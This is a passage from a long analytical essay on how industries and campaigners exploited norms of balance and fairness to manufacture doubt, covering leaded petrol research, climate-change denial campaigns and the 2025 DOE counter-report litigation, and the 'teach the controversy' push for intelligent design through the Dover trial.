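The drivers' results hardly differed. The garage workers who handled leaded petrol had probably absorbed more lead than the others, but the doctors found no recognisable case of poisoning among them. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided the authorities regulated it properly.

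The study was careful but narrow. Its subjects were all adult men, typically exposed for about two years. The committee noted the small numbers and the short time, and warned that longer use might lead to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It urged Congress to pay for more research.

The government did not continue the work. Rosner and Markowitz quote Kehoe's explanation that, because the committee had found no immediate danger, further studies should proceed "at the expense of the industry most concerned". Sales resumed in 1926.

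### Kehoe's rule

At the conference Kehoe had promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, the company would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he said, people should judge such a useful material "solely on the basis of facts". In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) calls this the "show me the data" approach, and the historian Alan Loeb calls it the Kehoe rule. It amounts to presuming that lead is safe until somebody demonstrates harm. A New York hospital director at the same meeting proposed instead that, because leaded petrol was under suspicion, the companies should withhold it until somebody had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

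Strictly applied, the hospital director's rule would keep almost everything off the market. As J. F. Cole, who defended leaded petrol in the 1970s, pointed out, nobody can ever be certain that a substance has no ill effects. But Kehoe's rule is also flawed when the harm is slow and hard to recognise. Chronic lead poisoning comes on gradually and resembles other illnesses, so proof could take decades, and the companies could sell the fuel in the meantime. Loeb observed that Ethyl did well under the rule whether or not lead proved harmful, while the public bore all the risk.

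The rule also changed the research sponsor's incentives. A company that can't sell a product until studies show it is safe has good reason to want quick and thorough studies. Under Kehoe's rule, Ethyl lost nothing when a study was slow or ended with a call for further study. As the sponsor, it could also influence which questions scientists asked.

According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. He described his laboratory as the only source of new information on health standards for lead. None of this shows that he falsified anything, but anyone who wanted to meet his demand for data had to rely largely on data he had produced.

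Meanwhile, exposure to lead grew. American manufacturers were using over 100,000 tons of lead a year in the additive by the early 1950s and over 270,000 tons by the early 1970s, more than five times the amount that had worried Aub.

### Was the lead natural?

In 1925 Kehoe had also tested people who could not have been exposed to leaded petrol. He found them through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold it, and their faeces and urine still contained lead. Aub disagreed at the conference. He said that, using modern methods, he found no lead in the excreta of normal people and none in the bones of 10 of 26 amputees.

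Kehoe used his finding to argue that lead was a natural part of the environment and that some absorption was normal. He concluded from studies of volunteers that the body usually reaches a balance, excreting as much lead as it takes in. He put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and said that small children did not get lead poisoning with less than 80 micrograms of lead in 100 grams of blood.

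In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to work out the age of the Earth, challenged the first step of Kehoe's argument. Kehoe had shown that Americans typically had lead in their bodies, but had only assumed that this was natural. Patterson estimated that pre-industrial air had contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much, and the level Kehoe considered safe was 200,000 times the pre-industrial level. Patterson also estimated that the typical American had at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in the blood.

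If he was right, the men from Columbus were like the untreated guinea pigs. They had not been exposed to leaded petrol, but they could have absorbed lead from paint, pipes or food, and Kehoe had used them to define normal lead levels.

Patterson estimated natural lead levels from geochemistry, since he could not test the blood of people who had lived before lead mining. A hundredfold rise in lead does not by itself prove that anyone is ill. Patterson suspected that the recognised disease was the extreme end of a continuous range, and that smaller doses did damage that doctors could not detect or would attribute to something else, but he had no direct evidence of that damage.

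Kehoe and Patterson both testified in June 1966 before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution. Kehoe said that there was "no reasonable basis for anxiety" about lead in the air. He also said that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in the general population. Patterson saw this as the problem, and said that health agencies violated their duty to the public when they worked with an industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

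When asked what his figures meant, Patterson replied that it depended on the purpose, and that people who wanted to sell the additive would look at the data differently from people who wanted to protect public health. This was a fair answer, because his figures established how much lead people were exposed to but not how much harm it did. A senator's conclusion would therefore depend on which side he thought had to prove its case.

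### Children's teeth and the phase-out

In 1971 a National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the evidence on lead in the air. Patterson was not a member, and critics complained that the panel relied heavily on industry scientists.

The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol on 23 February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. The agency had thus abandoned Kehoe's rule. Its case rested on changes in the production of haem, the part of haemoglobin that carries oxygen, in people with over 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. That is about half of Kehoe's threshold for small children. The regulator, rather than the industry as with tobacco, had to search for scientists who dissented from the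 accepted view. The official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support the proposal in public, partly because few had published studies that backed it.

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, supplied some of the missing evidence in 1979. Lead in blood mainly reflects recent exposure, but the dentine in teeth stores lead for years, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth that schoolchildren had shed. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. Those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on an IQ test than those with the least, and their teachers rated them as more distractible and less organised. The researchers adjusted for parents' intelligence and education, among other things. As with smoking, an experiment that could settle the question would have been unethical.

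In 1991, twelve years after Needleman's study, two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for the defence in a lead-pollution case accused him of scientific misconduct. They objected to how he had selected children and analysed the results. Inquiries by his university and by federal officials confirmed that he had made errors but found no misconduct. Scientists are entitled to challenge each other's methods, but a misconduct case threatens a researcher's career in a way that a critical article does not.

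By then leaded petrol had nearly gone from American roads. Type Investigations (2000) dates the US ban to 1986, although a complete ban on its sale for road vehicles took effect only in 1996. Health was one reason for the phase-out, but lead also ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust, so even a government that believed Kehoe would have needed unleaded petrol. After the phase-out, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than 75 per cent. Exposure to lead from other sources also declined over those years, so petrol doesn't account for the whole fall. But blood lead could hardly have fallen so far if most of it had been natural. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, states that no level of lead is known to be safe.

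### The law on balanced committees

In 1972 Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs the panels of outsiders who advise federal agencies. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the committee's work. Agencies must also keep special interests from inappropriately influencing the committee.

The phrase "points of view" can refer to areas of expertise or to opinions about the evidence. A committee on childhood lead poisoning could need a paediatrician, a toxicologist and a housing official, or it could need both members who believe that small amounts of lead are harmful and members who doubt it. On the second reading, an agency could keep appointing doubters however strong the evidence became. The law doesn't require a point of view to meet any standard of evidence, just as the Fairness Doctrine set no such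 standard for a "responsible" speaker.

The difference mattered in a 2002 dispute over the committee that advises the government on preventing lead poisoning in children. The health department rejected several candidates its own specialists had supported and chose others, some of whom had worked for the lead industry. Critics accused it of packing the committee just as the members were about to consider a stricter standard for lead in children's blood. An official could use the balance requirement to defend the new members as a missing point of view, while a critic could use it to object to them as a special interest. Opponents of a government climate panel made the same objection in 2025.

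Such a seat is more useful to a company than a paragraph in a newspaper, because a committee member helps write the advice. The cigarette makers' scientific director could only reply to the Surgeon General's announcement after it was out.

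## Climate change: from the Fairness Doctrine to official counter-reports

Opponents of climate regulation wanted both the newspaper space cigarette makers had asked for and the kind of expert panel the lead industry preferred. One of their main think tanks began by using the Fairness Doctrine to defend a missile programme.

### Missile defence on public television

In 1984 the physicists Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. All three had advised the government during the Cold War, and Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Most American scientists opposed the plan, and by May 1986 about 6,500 academics had pledged to take no research money from it. *From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes,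 2015) recounts how the founders replied that scientists were still debating the matter, so the media owed the dissenters equal time.

In 1986 public television stations were preparing to show a programme from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed the missile plan. Jastrow thought it one-sided. Stations across the country received letters warning that the Fairness Doctrine could oblige them to give airtime to contrasting views if they showed it. Jastrow reported with satisfaction that very few stations broadcast the programme, according to scepticwatch's *Star Wars* (2012), a set of extracts from Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*.

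The FCC had complained a year earlier that the doctrine discouraged controversial programmes in this way. But Jastrow had an interest in crediting his own letters, and some stations may have had other reasons for declining.

Missile defence is also an awkward example of manufactured doubt. Nobody had built such a system, so there was no finding to dispute, and Oreskes and Conway call the claims on both sides projections. Pledging to refuse money is also partly a political act, so the 6,500 signatures are weaker evidence than twenty-nine laboratory results. They do show that the three men asking for equal time had little support among their colleagues.

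By the time the institute turned to climate change, the FCC had stopped enforcing the Fairness Doctrine, so the institute had to rely on journalists' habit of presenting both sides. In 1989 it published a report that attributed most of the warming up to then to the Sun, and the institute's founders briefed White House staff on it.

Oreskes thinks the founders acted from conviction, unlike the cigarette executives, who had a product to sell. The founders had spent their careers opposing communism, and they saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. Her account of the three men has critics. Nierenberg's son and two co-authors, for example, argued that Nierenberg's views on a 1983 climate report matched those of the other scientists who wrote it. In Hamblin's *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (2011), the historian Spencer Weart calls the book mostly "a prosecutor's case, and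 a convincing one".

### What scientists did not yet know

In 1990, climate scientists knew that carbon dioxide traps heat, and Charles David Keeling's measurements had shown its concentration rising since 1958. They expected the Earth to warm as people burned more coal, oil and gas, but their estimates of how much it would warm if carbon dioxide doubled ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius.

In 1990, climate scientists did not yet agree that people had caused the warming already measured. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research, wrote that year that the warming was about as large as natural variation. It expected unequivocal detection of a human influence to take a decade or more. In 1995 it concluded that the "balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence. By 2004 Oreskes had examined nearly a thousand peer-reviewed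 papers and found none that disputed human-caused warming.

In 1991, a coal company's spokesman could truthfully say that scientists had not proved that people had warmed the Earth. Many listeners would have thought he meant that scientists doubted people would warm it.

### The plans of 1991 and 1998

Coal and electricity companies created the Information Council for the Environment in 1991. Its planners aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", according to strategy papers that reporters soon obtained. They targeted older, less-educated men and younger women on low incomes. They recruited three scientists who doubted the danger, Patrick Michaels, Robert Balling and Sherwood Idso, and tested advertisements in small cities such as Flagstaff, Arizona. In one advertisement, they asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the Earth was getting warmer. A single city can cool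 for years while the planet warms, so cooling in Minneapolis, even if real, would not have been evidence against global warming.

The council bought its space, while the Global Climate Coalition worked more on officials and the press. Oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations maintained the coalition from 1989 to 2002. In 1995, scientists from its member companies wrote in a draft primer for the coalition that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", and that the contrarian theories did not offer convincing arguments against it. The coalition removed the discussion of contrarian theories before circulating the primer, and the draft became public only through a lawsuit years later.

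The coalition also attacked Benjamin Santer, a lead author of the IPCC chapter that found the discernible human influence. *The New McCarthyism* (Oreskes and Conway, 2015) describes how the coalition accused him of making unauthorised changes to the chapter to make global warming look more certain. Seitz repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. Santer had revised the chapter in response to reviewers' comments, as the IPCC's rules required. Like the misconduct case against Herbert Needleman over his lead research, the accusation shifted attention from a result to the honesty of the person who had reported it.

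In December 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Early the next year the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, assembled a team that included people from Exxon, Chevron and the Marshall Institute. In April the team drafted the Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan, which listed its goals under the heading "Victory Will Be Achieved When". Average citizens and the media would recognise uncertainties in climate science. Media coverage would show "balance on climate science" and treat challenges to the prevailing view as valid. Supporters of the treaty would appear out of touch with reality.

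The team proposed to measure its progress by tracking the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, the number of science writers briefed, and the number of radio appearances by scientists who questioned the prevailing view. It also wanted to recruit and train five independent scientists to work with the media, preferably people who had not been prominent in the debate. A reporter who phoned one of them to balance a story would have been speaking to a source the industry had trained to talk to reporters.

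The oil industry's plan sets out the exploitation of a balance norm more plainly than anything in the tobacco papers. The cigarette makers' publicists offered journalists a list of sceptics "to ensure balance", but the oil industry's team included balance in its written definition of victory. A journalist who considered balance good practice would have been helping the team reach its target. The plan was a draft, however, and it is unclear how much of it the companies paid for or carried out.

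Company papers also require some care when used as evidence of intent. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, warn that an executive who expects a lawsuit may write memos partly for a future court. The warning applies less to the 1991 and 1998 plans, which leaked within months. The people who wrote them were trying to persuade colleagues and sponsors, so if anything they had reason to exaggerate what the campaign could do.

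### Exxon's advertisements and its forecasts

Mobil began buying space on the opinion page of the *New York Times* in the early 1970s for "advertorials", advertisements written like editorials, and continued after merging with Exxon in 1999. An advertorial of March 2000, "Unsettled Science", reproduced a genuine record of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who reconstructed the record, complained that the company had used it misleadingly, since one patch of ocean could not show what was happening to the whole planet.

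In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) coded 187 company documents from 1977 to 2014 by the position each took on whether climate change was real and human-caused. About 80 per cent of the internal documents and 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that it was. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

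ExxonMobil objected that the comparison mixed up two companies, since Exxon had done most of the early research and Mobil had bought most of the early advertisements. The objection is reasonable for the years before the merger, but it does not excuse later advertisements such as "Unsettled Science", which the combined company placed when it had both firms' research to draw on.

The company has also maintained that its public statements reflected the uncertainty of the time. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested this claim in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*. They compared the temperature projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on how they were compared. On average, the projections implied warming of about 0.2 degrees per decade.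 The scientists also expected the human influence to become detectable around 2000, which was close to when it did.

Exxon's researchers attached wide margins to their projections, so the accuracy of those projections doesn't prove that the researchers were sure of them. The projections also largely agreed with those of academics and governments, so the company had no secret knowledge. But as early as 1977, one of the researchers, James Black, told Exxon's management committee that scientists generally agreed that people were most likely to change the climate through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. His colleagues expected warming, though they disagreed about how much.

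The company's defence works for some statements but not others. An executive who told the public in 1990 that scientists had not yet detected a human influence on the climate would have been agreeing with the IPCC. But in October 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years before, although surface thermometers showed that it had warmed. Honest doubt about the size of future warming could not have justified that claim.

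### Counting the balanced articles

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, measured how often American newspapers gave the dissenters equal weight. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles about global warming that they found in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002. Coders then judged how each article handled the question of whether people were contributing to the warming.

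| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Presented only the view that people contribute | 6% |
| Gave both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both views roughly equal attention | 53% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubts | 6% |

The 53 per cent became the standard figure for false balance in climate reporting. It needs some qualification because it combines fifteen years of articles, starting in 1988. In 1990 the IPCC thought that natural variation might explain the warming so far, so a reporter who gave natural and human causes equal space that year could have been describing the science accurately. Such an article would have been much harder to defend in 2001.

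The trend over time reflects worse on the newspapers. The Boykoffs found that most coverage in 1988 and 1989 stressed the human contribution, but that balanced accounts predominated from 1990, during a decade when scientists were becoming more certain of that contribution. The Marshall Institute's report and the coal companies' council date from the start of this period, but so do the first serious proposals to limit emissions. Once politicians disagreed about policy, political reporters would naturally call both parties, and a count of articles can't separate the effect of that habit from the effect of the industry's efforts.

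Maxwell Boykoff found a worse result for television news. He coded as balanced about 70 per cent of the segments he examined from the main American networks between 1995 and 2004. He then repeated the count for newspapers and found that balanced articles had become rare in the leading American papers by 2006.

McAllister and colleagues (2021) extended the count in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, coding 4,856 articles that 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published between 2005 and 2019. About 90 per cent represented the human contribution accurately. Accuracy dipped in 2010, soon after somebody stole and published climate researchers' emails from the University of East Anglia. Several conservative papers, such as Britain's *Daily Mail* and Canada's *National Post*, were significantly less accurate than the rest.

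So newspapers no longer habitually present human-caused warming as an evenly matched debate. However, the recount covers only the Boykoffs' original question of how articles portray the human contribution to warming. Its coders would count an article as accurate if it correctly blamed people for the warming, even if it misled readers about how severe the warming will be or what it would cost to stop.

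*Discrepancy in Scientific Authority and Media Visibility of Climate Change Scientists and Contrarians* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compares how often 386 prominent contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists were named in about 100,000 English-language media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles than the scientists, but the difference was only 1 per cent in a selection of mainstream outlets.

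The scientists had far greater standing in the research literature, so equal visibility was not necessarily fair. The comparison is also biased, because the researchers found many of the contrarians on lists of people known for disputing climate science in public but chose the scientists for their citations, and many well-cited scientists never speak to a reporter. An article that quoted a contrarian to rebut him counted as much as one that praised him. The difference between the mainstream outlets and the rest is more reliable, because the same people were counted in both. Much of the contrarians' extra visibility came from newer outlets, including blogs, where no editor was trying to be balanced.

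### The Energy Department's five authors

The dissenters had long produced documents that looked like official science. Oreskes describes an article that circulated with a petition against the climate consensus. Its publishers had laid it out like a paper from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the Academy issued a statement dissociating itself from the article. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, funded a "Nongovernmental" panel on climate change as an alternative to the IPCC.

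In 2025 the US government produced a counter-report of its own. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers for a Climate Working Group: the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin, the economist Ross McKitrick, and John Christy and Roy Spencer, who compile satellite temperature records. He chose them soon after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026). The group's report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, came out in July.

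In his foreword, Wright wrote that he had picked the authors partly for their willingness to "elevate the debate". They did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the effects on the United States would probably be milder than most scientists believe. They also disputed the usual conclusions about crops and hurricanes, among other things. Thirty years earlier, the industry's advertisements had questioned whether the Earth was warming at all. That position had become hard to defend, and the doubt had shifted to how much the warming mattered.

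More than 85 scientists answered with a joint review of over 400 pages. In a separate report that September, the National Academies judged the evidence that greenhouse gases harm Americans to be beyond scientific dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* quotes a verdict from the scientific community that the five authors had been "cherry-picking evidence" and exaggerating uncertainties.

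A long rebuttal like this can look like one side of a debate, but without a reply, a government report by five authors goes unanswered. Even after the department had disbanded the group, a department spokesperson told Axios that it would "continue to engage in the debate" (*Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science*, 2025). The critics had little choice but to respond, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already citing the report and would read comments on its proposal before deciding.

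The US government had used a like-minded panel before. In 1976 the director of the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength. *Merchants of Doubt* describes them as hawks who already believed that the CIA underestimated the threat. They found that the Soviets had spent heavily on a new kind of submarine detection, but they found no sign of a working system. They suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one in secret. A dissenting member might have suggested that the system had simply failed.

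### The lawsuit over balance

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings and balanced membership. This time defenders of the scientific consensus were appealing to balance, objecting to a panel made up entirely of dissenters.

The department dissolved the group within weeks, and the plaintiffs told the court that "the rule of law is not a game of catch me if you can". On 17 September Judge William Young held that the law applied to the group. The Justice Department later stopped disputing that the government had broken the law, and Young ordered the release of the group's records. According to the records, the group had met in secret at least 18 times. Down To Earth's *Trump's plan to wipe out US climate rules* (2026) also mentions emails suggesting that political appointees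 had tried to direct the review.

Young ruled on 30 January 2026 that the Energy Department had violated the law. Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco* quotes his list of violations, which included failing to maintain "fair balance". He treated the violations as established because the department had not denied them. The plaintiffs had also named the EPA and its head, Lee Zeldin, but Young found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken the law.

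The plaintiffs therefore won on the balance requirement without the judge having to decide whether one mainstream scientist among the five would have been enough, or whether the membership should have matched the distribution of expert opinion. A future energy secretary could repeat the radio station's format on a government panel by appointing three dissenters and three mainstream scientists, then hold every meeting in public and claim to have met the requirement.

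### The endangerment finding

The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to determine whether emissions from new vehicles endanger the public. The agency found in 2009 that they do, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. The EPA cited the working group's report several times when it proposed rescinding the finding in July 2025.

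The final rule of February 2026 rescinded the finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles, but by then the EPA had abandoned the report. RealClimate's *EPA's final* ruling on CO2* (2026), a post on a climate scientists' blog, quotes the EPA's statement that it was not relying on the group's work "for any aspect of this final action". The EPA instead argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change.

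The agency thus repealed the finding without proving the five authors right. Their report may have made the proposal easier to defend in public, but the final rule rests on a reading of the law. The agency still did not concede the science. *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) quotes its explanation that, on its reading of the law, it "cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies". This wording lets the agency refer to controversies without naming one or weighing the evidence on it. The cigarette makers' research committee had used similar wording for years.

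States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In a July 2026 motion, which Menton (2026) quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, many of them argued that the report had also affected the rule's claim that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. They said the agency had first based that claim on a draft by the working group, then substituted a new analysis without disclosing its methods and data beforehand. Menton, who supports the repeal, calls the complaint trivial and suspects the challengers of stalling. By mid-August the court had not set a schedule for arguments on the merits, according to his post, which appeared on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science.

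## Intelligent design: "teach the controversy" in American schools

Opponents of evolution in the United States asked schools to give their views a fair hearing. Most people think a good teacher lets pupils compare ideas and make up their own minds, and a campaign can use that expectation much as the cigarette companies used reporters' expectation of balance. Unlike those companies, these campaigners had no product to protect. Most were Christians who believed that Darwin's theory contradicted the Bible or corrupted society. They also faced a legal obstacle that oil companies did not. The American constitution forbids public schools to promote a religion, and each time a court enforced that rule, the campaigners reduced what they asked for.

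### Equal time for creation

In the 1920s several states banned the teaching of evolution, and in 1925 Tennessee prosecuted a teacher, John Scopes, for teaching it. The Supreme Court struck down Arkansas's ban in 1968. As the federal judge John Jones recounts in *Kitzmiller et al. v Dover Area School District et al* (2005), opponents of evolution then obtained "balanced treatment" laws, which required a teacher who taught evolution to spend equal time on the biblical account of creation. An appeals court rejected one of these in 1975 because it gave the Bible's version a preferred position. Later laws left out the Bible and required "creation science", which put the same beliefs into scientific language.

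In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1982), a federal court struck down one of the creation science laws and objected to what it called a "contrived dualism". Creation scientists assumed that only two explanations of life were possible, so they counted every difficulty for evolution as evidence for creation. They also relied on supernatural intervention, which nobody can test, and the court concluded that creation science was not science.

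Louisiana defended a similar law by saying it protected academic freedom and let pupils hear all the evidence. The Supreme Court did not believe this and struck the law down in *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987). Louisiana's teachers could already teach any scientific theory, so the law gave them no new freedom. The law let schools leave out evolution, but required those that taught it to teach creation science too. The Court reasoned that a legislature that wanted pupils to learn more science would have encouraged the teaching of every scientific theory of human origins.

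### A designer without a name

Intelligent design is the claim that some features of living things are too complex to have arisen by natural causes and must be the work of an intelligent agent. Its best-known scientific advocate, the biochemist Michael Behe, relies on what he calls irreducible complexity. A system is irreducibly complex if it stops working when it loses any one of its parts. One of his examples is the flagellum, a tail that some bacteria spin like a propeller. Behe argues that the flagellum could not have evolved piece by piece through natural selection, because natural selection preserves only what works and the unfinished versions would have been useless.

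Biologists reply that an unfinished flagellum could have been useful for something else. Some bacteria secrete proteins through a simpler structure that resembles part of the flagellum. Similarly, bones that once belonged to the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear. Behe admitted in 2001 that his definition had a defect, because it concerned removing parts from a working system, while evolution has to bring the parts together.

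The argument from complexity to a designer is much older than biochemistry. Thomas Aquinas used a version of it in the thirteenth century and said the designer was God. Advocates of intelligent design officially leave the designer unnamed. *Biological design in science classrooms*, by their critics Scott and Matzke, traces this to efforts to produce a kind of creationism less vulnerable in court.

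### The Wedge document

The Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, became the movement's main sponsor. In 1999 a strategy paper from its Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture appeared online and became known as the Wedge document. Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's `Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005) quotes the five-year goal of making intelligent design "an accepted alternative in the sciences" and the twenty-year goal of making it "the dominant perspective in science". The planners wanted to overthrow materialism, the view that matter is all there is, which they blamed for undermining personal responsibility in criminal justice and welfare. They planned to start with research and writing, followed by publicity and then "cultural confrontation", which might include legal help if schools resisted teaching design theory.

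The Discovery Institute's reply, *The "Wedge Document"*, confirms that the paper was genuine but calls it an early fundraising proposal that opponents had turned into an "urban legend" about a plot for theocracy. Fundraisers do exaggerate, and there is nothing sinister about wanting to change a culture. But the plan is awkward for the institute because it put research first, and the campaign reached the schools before the research had produced anything that biologists accepted.

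### The controversy in Congress, Ohio and Kansas

By 2001 the movement was making a more modest request, that schools "teach the controversy" over evolution. That June, Senator Rick Santorum proposed an amendment to a large education bill. The Discovery Institute had helped draft the amendment, which he introduced as "two rather innocuous sentences" (Congressional Record, 2001). Under the second, schools that taught evolution should help pupils understand "why this subject generates so much continuing controversy".

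If "controversy" means arguments among voters and school boards, the sentence is true, and a social studies teacher could teach a good lesson about it. Santorum told the Senate that the word referred to disagreements in scientific theories. A parent could easily agree to teaching the controversy in the first sense and then find the school teaching it in the second.

Officers of almost a hundred scientific societies asked Congress to drop the amendment. The National Center for Science Education's *Santorum Amendment Stripped from Education Bill* explains that Congress left it out of the bill and kept a weaker version only in the accompanying report. President Bush signed the bill in January 2002. In March, Santorum wrote a newspaper article about a dispute over Ohio's science standards, and two Ohio congressmen wrote to the state's education department. *Index to Creationist Claims* (Isaak,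 2006) lists both the article and the letter as sources for the claim that the amendment gave federal weight to teaching alternatives to evolution, even though it was not part of the law.

Ohio's board of education compromised later that year. Pupils would learn how scientists critically analyse evolution, but the board said it was not requiring schools to teach intelligent design. It dropped the provision in 2006, after the Dover ruling.

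Kansas held public hearings in May 2005 on whether to add criticisms of evolution to its science standards. Three members of the state board of education presided, and both sides could send witnesses. Critics of evolution testified, but scientific organisations stayed away. The American Association for the Advancement of Science declined its invitation because it expected the hearings to confuse the public about how science works. Scientists feared that answering the critics one for one would make biologists look evenly divided. They also doubted they could persuade the three members, who were known to favour the criticisms. Pedro Irigonegaray, a lawyer for the pro-evolution side, cross-examined the critics but called no witnesses.

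The boycott let the critics' supporters say that biologists were afraid to debate. The board adopted the critics' standards that November. Voters removed its majority the next year, and a new board reversed the decision in 2007.

### The statement read to pupils in Dover

Dover is a rural school district in Pennsylvania whose high school had about 1,000 pupils. In June 2004 William Buckingham, the chair of the school board's curriculum committee, complained that the biology textbook recommended by the district's teachers was "laced with Darwinism". According to the National Center for Science Education, he wanted a book that balanced creationism and evolution, and he added that the country was founded on Christianity.

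Buckingham later found *Of Pandas and People*, a book that presents the case for intelligent design. He told the board that the district wouldn't get its biology textbook unless he got *Pandas*. The teachers reluctantly agreed to keep *Pandas* in the classroom as a reference book, hoping to end the dispute, and the district soon received sixty donated copies. On 18 October the board voted 6–3 that pupils should learn of "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of other theories, including intelligent design. The board did not discuss what intelligent design was, and one member who voted for the change was still calling it "intelligence design" at the trial.

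The district then wrote a four-paragraph statement for ninth-grade biology classes, and Jones later went through it paragraph by paragraph.

| Paragraph | What the school told pupils | What Jones thought a pupil would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State standards require them to learn Darwin's theory and take a test that includes it | The school would rather not teach evolution, since it gives no such excuse for other topics |
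| 2 | The theory "is not a fact", is still being tested and has gaps | Evolution is unusually doubtful |
| 3 | Intelligent design is an explanation that "differs from Darwin's view", and *Pandas* is available | A scientific alternative exists, and it comes without a warning |
| 4 | They should keep an open mind and discuss the origins of life with their families | They can keep the beliefs they arrived with |

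Much of the statement is true. Scientists still test evolution, the theory has gaps, and an open mind is a good thing. The second paragraph correctly defines a theory as a well-tested explanation of a broad range of observations. But every scientific theory has gaps, and the school mentioned them only for evolution. A pupil who hears about the weaknesses of only one theory will reasonably conclude that it is weaker than the others. The statement could therefore mislead pupils without giving the two sides nearly equal time. Steven Fuller, a professor who testified for the school board, agreed that it was misleading.

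The biology teachers refused to read the statement, objecting that reading it "violates our responsibilities as professional educators" (American Institute of Physics). Administrators read it to the classes themselves, adding that there would be no other discussion and that teachers would not answer questions. Ronald Short, a new board member, told Education Week (2004) that the policy was an effort to teach critical thinking, but it is hard to see how pupils could have practised it when they could not discuss the statement or get answers to their questions.

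### Six weeks of testimony

Eleven parents sued the district in December 2004, and the trial ran from 26 September to 4 November 2005. Judge Jones had six weeks to hear expert witnesses, far longer than a reporter on deadline has, and he was prepared to decide which of them were right, unlike the FCC.

The parents' lawyers put the drafts of *Pandas* in evidence, several written before the Supreme Court ruled against creation science in 1987 and others afterwards. The early drafts defined creation as the abrupt appearance of life forms through an intelligent agency, "fish with fins and scales, birds with feathers". The later ones gave intelligent design the same definition. Shortly after the ruling, "intelligent design" had replaced "creation" and related words, which had appeared about 150 times. The publisher argued that it had rejected creationism by dropping the word. Jones thought that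 changing the words without changing the content showed the opposite.

A creationist past doesn't make an argument false, so the lawyers also had to address the science. In 1996 Behe had claimed that science would never find an evolutionary explanation for the immune system. On cross-examination the lawyers presented him with 58 peer-reviewed publications, nine books and several textbook chapters on how it had evolved. He replied that this was not "good enough". Presenting so many publications was partly for show, because their number doesn't show that they are right. Kenneth Miller, a biologist and textbook author, gave stronger evidence when he testified that studies published between 1996 and 2002 had confirmed each element of the evolutionary account. Behe also admitted that astrology would count as science under the broader definition he needed to include intelligent design.

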